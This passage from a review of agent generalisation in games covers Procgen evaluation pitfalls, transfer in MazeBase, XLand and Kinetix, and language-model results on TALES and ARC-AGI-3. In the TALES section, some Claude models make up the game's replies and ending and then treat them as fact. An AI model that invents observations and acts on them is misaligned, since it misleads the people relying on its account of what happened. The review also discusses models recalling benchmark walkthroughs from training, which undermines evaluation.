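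Keshari tested the second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the top one. The score in *Miner* fell slightly, to 0.47, so equivalent actions are probably not the main cause. The test is inconclusive because it did not combine actions that are equivalent only in some situations.

After correcting for multiple comparisons across eight games, Keshari found that agents that sampled their actions were clearly above the floor on held-out levels in five of them. The results for *BigFish* and *BossFight* were inconclusive, with six agents per game. In *Heist*, where the player must find keys to reach a gem, the agents completed about 29% of held-out levels, compared with about 32% for random play.

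The study also tested whether entropy could identify agents that have not learned, but measuring the floor is a more direct check. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability across actions, so a high value might mean that it has not settled on a way to play. With thresholds that Keshari chose, the entropy test flagged six of the eight games, including *Miner* and *FruitBot*, where the agents were far above the floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy was harmless because it came from spreading probability over buttons with the same effect.

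Keshari then examined the published test code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO and similar methods. In nine of these, sampling comes from a default or from reused training code rather than an explicit setting in the test code. Sampling is reasonable because it tests the policy that training produced, but the researchers may not have chosen it deliberately.

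Six of the eleven also report a running average of held-out scores collected during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the agent. They calculate the training score the same way, so the two scores are still comparable. Keshari examined code, not published results, and does not say that any published number is wrong.

The study covers only one algorithm and half of Procgen's games. Its agents were also weak, with an average held-out score of 0.19 on Procgen's scale, where 0 is what an agent can score without seeing the screen and 1 is close to the best possible. The two rules should differ less for agents with firmer preferences among actions, as they did in *StarPilot*. But agents that Keshari trained on *Heist* for 25 million steps still scored below 0 on held-out levels when taking their most probable actions.

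### Why a gap near zero can mean that nothing was learned

An agent that presses buttons at random has learned nothing, but its expected generalisation gap is zero if the training and held-out levels are equally hard. Kirk and colleagues gave this as a reason not to rely on the gap alone. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier noticed that some Procgen games had small gaps only because agents did badly on both sets of levels.

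In Keshari's results for *BossFight*, the agents with the smaller generalisation gap had barely learned to play. Agents with the IMPALA network scored 0.42 on training levels and 0.37 on held-out levels, a gap of 0.05, in a game where a perfect score is 13. Agents with the other network scored 2.98 and 2.35, a gap of about 0.6. Comparing only the gaps would make the IMPALA network look better at generalising.

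In *CoinRun*, the gap was 0.02, with average returns of 5.74 and 5.72. Both returns are above the random floor of about 3, but an agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 5. Most of the return on both sets therefore came from behaviour that needs no information about the level, such as running right and jumping, and that works equally well on any level. *StarPilot* also had a gap close to zero (−0.23), but its agents scored about 18 on both sets against a floor below 2, so they had learned something that worked on new levels.

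The gap can also grow while an agent gets better at held-out levels. In a second run of *StarPilot*, with 25 million steps and more copies of the game running in parallel, the gap rose to 2.11 and the held-out return rose from 18.35 to 27.87. In *Heist*, the same change also widened the gap, but the held-out return stayed at about 3, which is what random play achieves, while the training return rose from 4.42 to 6.94.

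Subtracting the floor from each average before comparing them removes one further source of error, which is that one set of levels may happen to be easier:

adjusted gap = (training return − training floor) − (held-out return − held-out floor)

In the shorter run of *Heist*, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. Subtracting these scores from the agent's returns reduces the gap from 1.54 to (4.42 − 3.54) − (2.88 − 3.15) = 1.15. The difference between the two random scores is small enough to be chance, but a researcher can't know that without measuring both. A random player has an adjusted gap of zero by definition, so researchers still need to check the held-out return itself.

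### What a fair comparison has to fix and report

Studies that measure generalisation in *CoinRun* can differ too much for their scores to be compared. Cobbe and colleagues (2018) trained each agent on at least 100 levels for 256 million steps. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each for 150,000 steps and scored them by their average reward on 500 unseen levels. They wanted to predict this score from the agents' network weights, so training many agents briefly suited their purpose. But without a random-policy baseline, it is hard to tell how much those agents had learned.

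To compare two methods, researchers have to fix the game's difficulty mode, the number of training levels and the number of training steps. Both methods should also get the same amount of tuning, on levels other than the test levels. Tuning on the test levels gradually makes them part of training, as happened with whole Atari games when researchers tuned their settings on the full suite.

Every agent has to be tested on the same levels. Procgen picks test levels at random unless the researcher sets a seed, so repeating a test on the same agent uses different levels. Keshari compared the held-out scores of the two networks in *Heist* on three random selections of levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a single test could have shown either a significant difference or none. Keshari recommends fixing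 these random choices and the statistical tests before looking at the results, and correcting for the number of games. The choice of statistical test changed one of Keshari's own counts. Under a simpler test, taking the most probable actions scored at or below the floor in three games. Under the planned test, it scored significantly below the floor in two games, and the results for *BigFish* and *BossFight* were inconclusive.

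The report should then state which version of the agent took the test and how it chose its actions, and give the training return, the held-out return and a random agent's return on both sets of levels. A stricter reference, such as an agent that cannot see the screen, is also useful. For *Building2Building*, Taboga and colleagues divide each score by that of a conventional heating controller, which shows whether an agent is worth using.

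In the longer run of *Heist*, the IMPALA network had a gap of 4.47 and the other network had a gap of 3.41, a highly significant difference. A paper that reported only the gaps could say that the second network reduced overfitting by about a quarter. But on the held-out levels, the IMPALA network scored 2.67, below the 3.15 from random play, and the other network scored 3.34, only slightly above it.

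## Whether sandbox skills carry over to new tasks and games

Held-out levels change a game's layout but keep its rules and goal. Sandbox designers also hoped that agents could reuse their skills in tasks they had never trained on, and perhaps in games from outside the sandbox. Agents trained on MazeBase's ten tasks failed at new MazeBase tasks, but agents trained on far more generated tasks have since succeeded at new ones in their own sandboxes. There is much less evidence that skills carry over to games from outside the sandbox. Results from language models are also harder to interpret, because their training data may have included information about famous games.

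### MazeBase: new tasks in familiar words

MazeBase gives the agent its instructions as short sentences. In one of two tests that went beyond the training tasks, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained networks on all ten tasks but kept a few of the tasks on artificially small maps, then tried those tasks on larger ones. Some of the networks handled the larger maps because they had learned from the other tasks what distant positions mean, though this worked only for positions that had appeared somewhere in training.

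The other test used tasks that the networks had never trained on, described in words from their training. For example, the networks had trained on "push the block to the left" and had to follow "go to the left". None of the networks succeeded.

The instruction stated the new goal, so the agent had the information it needed, unlike the agent in Biedenkapp's two-context example. But training had given it little reason to treat an instruction as a combination of parts. In the ten tasks, the instructions seem to have named an edge only when there was a block to push, so a network could score just as well by treating the whole sentence as a label for one routine. To follow the new instruction, it would have had to combine "go" from one task with "left" from another.

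### Training on millions of generated tasks

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents on a far larger set of tasks. In their three-dimensional sandbox, XLand, each task combines a world of floors, ramps and movable objects with a goal for the agent and, often, other players with their own goals. The generated goals combine simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere, standing near a purple pyramid or seeing an opponent. The agent's observation includes its goal, and the agent earns reward for as long as the goal holds. The same relations can define some familiar games, such as hide and seek, where one player's goal is to see the other and the other's goal is to stay unseen.

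Each agent in the final generation trained for about 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, covering roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The team then tested the agents on held-out tasks, some from the generator and others designed by hand, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and tag. Without further training, the agents earned some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve.

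An agent can earn some reward without playing well. The team reported that their agents often experimented, changing the state of the world until it matched the goal. An agent that receives its goal and can tell when it has reached it may make a lot of progress by trial and error. That skill carries over to new tasks, but it would help less in a game where one wrong move is fatal. After 30 minutes of focused training, the agents could also adapt to complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all.

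In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulator. Each task is an arrangement of circles and polygons, some connected by joints or fitted with motors and thrusters that the agent controls. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red, but the agent may have to operate a car in one task and a gripping arm in another. Training used the learnability score p(1 − p) described earlier to favour tasks that the agent won about half the time.

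The researchers tested the trained agent on 74 levels they had built by hand. It solved some of them without having seen them before. When it trained further on particular levels, it did much better than an agent starting from scratch, and it solved some that the other never learned.

| Sandbox | Training tasks | What was new in the test | Result with no further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeBase (2015) | 10 types | Goals described in known words | No network succeeded |
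| XLand (2021) | 3.4 million | Goals and worlds, some hand-designed | Some reward on every task that people could solve |
| Kinetix (2024) | Tens of millions | 74 hand-designed levels | Some levels solved |

The number of tasks is a plausible reason for the difference. Taiga and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when they divided a fixed amount of Atari training data among more variants. But the later agents also had larger networks, better algorithms and far more computing power, so comparing results across sandboxes does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

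The hand-designed tests also came from the teams that built the sandboxes, and they used the sandboxes' own parts. XLand's version of capture the flag, for example, is limited to what its relations can express. These experiments are good evidence that an agent can pursue new goals and operate new machines under mechanics it knows, but they don't show what happens when the mechanics change.

### From MazeBase to StarCraft

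Sukhbaatar and colleagues also moved agents out of their sandbox and into three small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. In one, two marines fight two others. In the other battles, the agent controls a fast, lightly armoured vehicle with a gun against one or two stronger enemies that fight at close range. To win, the vehicle has to fire, retreat while its gun reloads, then fire again, a tactic players call kiting.

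The researchers built each battle in MazeBase, trained a memory network there and tested it in *StarCraft* with no further training. They measured its win rate against the game's built-in opponent, then compared it with the win rates of a memory network trained in *StarCraft* itself and a fixed rule that always attacks the weakest enemy.

| Agent | Two against two | Kiting, one enemy | Kiting, two enemies |
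|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in *StarCraft* | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained in MazeBase | 65% | 96% | 72% |
| Always attacks the weakest enemy | 85% | 0% | 0% |

The kiting results are more impressive. The fixed rule never won those battles, so the agent must have learned in MazeBase to alternate between firing and retreating. In the battle between marines, the fixed rule beat both networks, and the agent's 65% win rate is weak evidence that it transferred any useful skill from MazeBase.

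Much of this success came from the design of the MazeBase battles, which copied those in *StarCraft*. The agent had a shooting range of seven squares, compared with four for its enemies. The enemies moved at about 60% of its speed, had more health and reloaded faster. The researchers also replaced some numbers in the agent's input with random ones 10% of the time, because it would meet unfamiliar values in *StarCraft*. Before the test, they rescaled health by a factor of 10 and positions and reloading times by a factor of 4.

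*MazeBase: A Sandbox for Learning from Games* tests whether a scenario in MazeBase can stand in for one in a game that is harder to train on, and states that it does not assess generalisation. The result supports using a sandbox this way. It does not show that training on the ten puzzle tasks would give an agent any advantage in *StarCraft*, because the agents transferred to that game had trained on MazeBase copies of its battles.

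### The first test on hand-written text games

TextWorld's list of 50 hand-written text games is a more independent test. Côté and colleagues started from a list that other researchers had used and replaced 20 games that were parodies or kept no score. Each agent had 1,000 turns per game and restarted whenever it lost. Its result was its highest score divided by the maximum possible score.

BYU and Golovin, the two agents that also played Treasure Hunter, scored zero on many games and low on most of the others. So did a simple agent that picked at random from eleven commands such as "north", "look" and "take all". None of the three finished a game. Some of their points are weak evidence of skill. In *Advent*, all three had the same score because the player starts with 36 points. The simple agent did fairly well in *Detective*, which a player can get through mostly by walking around.

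None of the three agents had trained in TextWorld, so their 2018 scores measure how hard the games were for agents of the time, not transfer from the sandbox. BYU relied on associations between words, and Golovin on a language model trained on fantasy books and on commands taken from game guides. Measuring transfer would require training only one of two copies of an agent on generated games, then comparing their scores on the list.

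### Language models on generated and hand-written games

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined generated and hand-written text games in *TALES*, a benchmark of 122 tasks, and have since added models from 2026. Four groups of games, which they call synthetic, come from systems built for training AI agents and include ten TextWorld cooking games, household chores and school science experiments. The fifth group is Jericho, a collection of 54 hand-written games that range from an office worker's ordinary morning to a horror story.

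One short prompt tells the model that it is playing a text game, should aim for the highest score and can type "help" when stuck. The model then has 100 turns. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the ten best models, and the score that a walkthrough (a list of commands known to work) reaches after 100 turns.

| Group | Games | Average length of walkthrough | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.4 | Walkthrough at 100 turns |
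|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 12 | 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 58.2 |

The ten best models scored between 82 and 100 on every group of synthetic games but between 14 and 23 on Jericho. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested only on Jericho, reached 24.9 in its first 100 turns.

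Part of this gap comes from the turn limit, since even the walkthrough earns only 58.2 on Jericho in 100 turns. Fable 5 scored about 39% of that. But the limit does not explain the whole gap, because seven of the Jericho games take no more than 50 turns and the best models still did not finish them consistently.

The strongest models scored much higher when given more turns. With 500 turns per game, GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 57.0, while the walkthrough reached 95.8. GPT-6 Astra was 29 to 33 points behind the walkthrough at every limit from 100 to 500 turns. In 21 games, the walkthrough earned the maximum score within 500 turns, but none of GPT-6 Astra's five attempts did.

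Weaker models tended to stop making progress before their turns ran out. In the adventure game *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points by turn 71, then spent the last 30 turns revisiting places and retrying things that had not worked. About half of Jericho runs by strong models contained a repeating cycle of commands. Models that reason at length before acting averaged 16.2 on Jericho, against 10.0 for models that do not, but fell into such cycles almost as often.

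A near-perfect score on generated games is therefore a poor guide to the score on hand-written ones. However, some features of how a model played the generated games did predict its improvement on hand-written ones. The researchers gave seven models 300 turns and measured how much each one gained on Jericho. The features predicted the order of these gains with a rank correlation of up to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Models that kept repeating failed commands gained the least. Because the study tested several features on only seven models, the highest correlation would probably be lower on new models.

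TALES, like the 2018 list, does not measure transfer from a sandbox, because its models were not trained on TextWorld and then tested on Jericho. They relied on their general training for both sets of games, so the comparison shows that the hand-written games are harder but does not show how much practice on generated games would help.

Small differences in the set-up also change the scores. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 18% on TextWorld, 32% when told in advance what "help" would have printed, and 39% when given a list of valid commands at each turn. Newer Claude models often kept writing after their first command, making up the game's replies and even its ending, and then treated these inventions as fact. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses did this, and its average peak score was 5.3% instead of 38.9%. Cui and colleagues now have most of these models submit each command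 through a separate tool.

### How pretraining changes what "unseen" means

Unlike an agent that starts with random weights, a language model may have information about a game before playing it, because its training text may include reviews, guides and complete solutions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first turn in *Zork I* included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues are certain that the leading models have a good deal of knowledge about the Jericho games.

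They suspect that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at using this knowledge, rather than having more of it. Earlier models would start a remembered sequence and then get stuck in loops after a death or an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra returned to the sequence and carried on. Part of its score of 66.9 therefore comes from carrying out a known plan, which is difficult but a different skill from working out how an unfamiliar game behaves. That share is hard to estimate from these runs.

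Prior knowledge can't explain the gap between synthetic and hand-written games, because it should help most with famous hand-written games. If anything, it makes the gap look smaller than it is. However, it makes comparisons over time unreliable. An agent that learned the Jericho games from scratch had no solutions to remember, while a 2026 model might, so their scores on those games are not evidence of the same skill.

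Generating a new game only partly prevents a model from relying on what it saw in training. A new seed gives a map, a set of objects and a quest that no one has written about, but TextWorld's rules have been public since 2018, so a model may well know that it has to open a closed fridge before it can take the apple. A fixed set of generated games also becomes a less reliable test over time. The ten TextWorld games in TALES come from a public competition, and Cui and colleagues have released more than 47,000 records of play on which future models could train. With a sandbox, researchers can easily replace such a set by generating another one.

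An agent can also acquire a walkthrough during the test itself. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, gave a language model repeated attempts at the same five Jericho games. Their method, EARN, stores the best sequence of commands so far and replays it in the final attempts for as long as the game's situation matches the stored one. The model itself does not change. In the last four attempts, replay replaced between 79% and 86% of the model's calls for new commands.

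EARN resembles the Brute, the Atari program that memorised button presses, except that EARN stops replaying when the situation no longer matches. This is a sensible way to do a repeated job well. But for measuring generalisation, a score from the thirtieth attempt at a fixed game is very different from a score on the first, and readers need to know which one a paper reports.

The best remedy for prior exposure is an unpublished game. The SIMA 2 team chose a recent release partly for this reason, and Cui and colleagues recommend adding new hand-made games and keeping them private. This is difficult for text games because good ones take a long time to write and the first public test exposes them.

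### ARC-AGI-3: new games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of games that come with no instructions, list of objects or stated goal. It belongs to a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began to test how well a system handles problems it has not met before. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, and the player has a small set of actions. Earlier general game-playing competitions also tested programs on changing games, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues noted that one of the best known supplied the rules and a simulator for trying out moves.

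According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and used for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are private and used for a competition. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, says the test "can't be memorized" because of the hidden games.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection benchmark whose separately designed games share one interface. The levels within each game form a small family. *VISTA* (2026) describes them as sharing underlying mechanics while adding new objects, layouts or constraints. An agent therefore has to work out new rules in every game and then reuse what it has learned from one level to the next.

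The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. Level l of a game with L levels has the weight wₗ = l/(1 + 2 + … + L), so later levels count for more. If people need hₗ actions on a level and the agent needs aₗ, then

score = min( Σ wₗ , Σ wₗ · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) )

where both sums run over the levels that the agent completed. The square makes inefficiency expensive, since an agent that needs twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit.

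Suppose a game has four levels and people need 20 actions on each. An agent completes the first three in 20, 40 and 25 actions and fails the fourth. The levels have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent's credits are 1, 0.25, 0.64 and 0. Its score is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.192, or about 34%, although it finished three of the four levels. A low average can therefore come from an agent that finishes many levels slowly.

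Counting actions also deals with a problem in the definition of zero-shot generalisation. These agents do not train on the games, in that their weights stay fixed, but they clearly learn while they play. ARC-AGI-3 penalises that learning, because each action used to find out what a button does lowers the score.

### From half a per cent to a hundred

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best verified score on its semi-private games was 0.51%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the scores from the foundation's December results.

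| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

A harness is the software that passes the game state to the model and sends its actions back. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one action to the next and condenses a long history to fit. Both columns show the same model playing without instructions, so differences of 30 to 50 points within a row come from memory, not training.

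In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score tripled once the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its verified score was therefore partly a result of losing what it had found out earlier, and did not prove that it could not learn new games.

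The standard harness treats every company's model alike, which makes it better for comparing them. The adapter comes closer to showing what a model can do when its memory works, but scores with it are now so near the ceiling that they hardly distinguish the models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the September launch, so details from that month may be out of date.

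Results on the public games are weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues reported 98.98% on them in July with a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. The idea is good, and ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do something similar unprompted, writing the games as logical rules in its own shorthand. But Zeng and colleagues ran one model on every game, reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the higher score, which raises the average. The public games may also be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on them and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

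Much smaller systems have made progress too. Tufa Labs, the company behind the winning entry in the 2026 competition, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model that ran offline for nine hours on one graphics processor. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts to files it can consult later. Its weights were not trained on the test games.

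Some of the early difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text, with short strings instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. Some spatial puzzles could not be converted to text, so the copies are not exact and may be easier. People's advantage of needing fewer actions also disappeared in these versions. A low score on the original games can therefore reflect trouble reading the grid as well as working out the rules.

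### What unfamiliar games say for varied collections

Côté and colleagues objected that Atari's games were too distinct for research on transfer. ARC-AGI-3's games are also distinct, and the strongest models now play them about as efficiently as people who are new to them. These models probably rely on a general ability to experiment, infer rules and plan, which they acquired before the test, since knowledge of one game's rules can't carry over to another. A sandbox with one fixed set of mechanics is badly suited to measuring this ability, because an agent can learn the mechanics in training and doesn't need to discover them in the test.

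A varied collection's scores can show that a model copes with new rules only if the test games stay hidden and the scores are scaled against people's results on first exposure. Atari meets neither condition, since its games are famous and its human reference player had time to practise. Even when a collection meets both, a high score does not show which experience taught the model to cope, because companies do not train their models on one known set of games.

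Hidden games also stop being useful as a test once models score 100% on them. Models took about nine months to reach that score on ARC-AGI-3 under its more generous conditions, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans a successor for early 2027. Designing each new set by hand is slow, so *AI GameStore* (2026) proposed having a language model, with people checking its work, write new games based on popular titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. Seven leading models briefly played its first set of 100 games, and the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

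The method combines features of both kinds of benchmark. As with Atari, the ideas come from commercial designers who had no stake in any learning method, and as with a sandbox, researchers can ask for more games when the old ones become familiar. But a game based on a bestseller is not wholly unfamiliar, because a model trained on text about the original may recognise its rules in the copy. These games therefore lie somewhere between *Zork I* and the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 in how much a model could have learned about them beforehand. The scores date from February 2026, before newer models raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from under 1% to 100%, so they are probably a poor guide to how current models would do.
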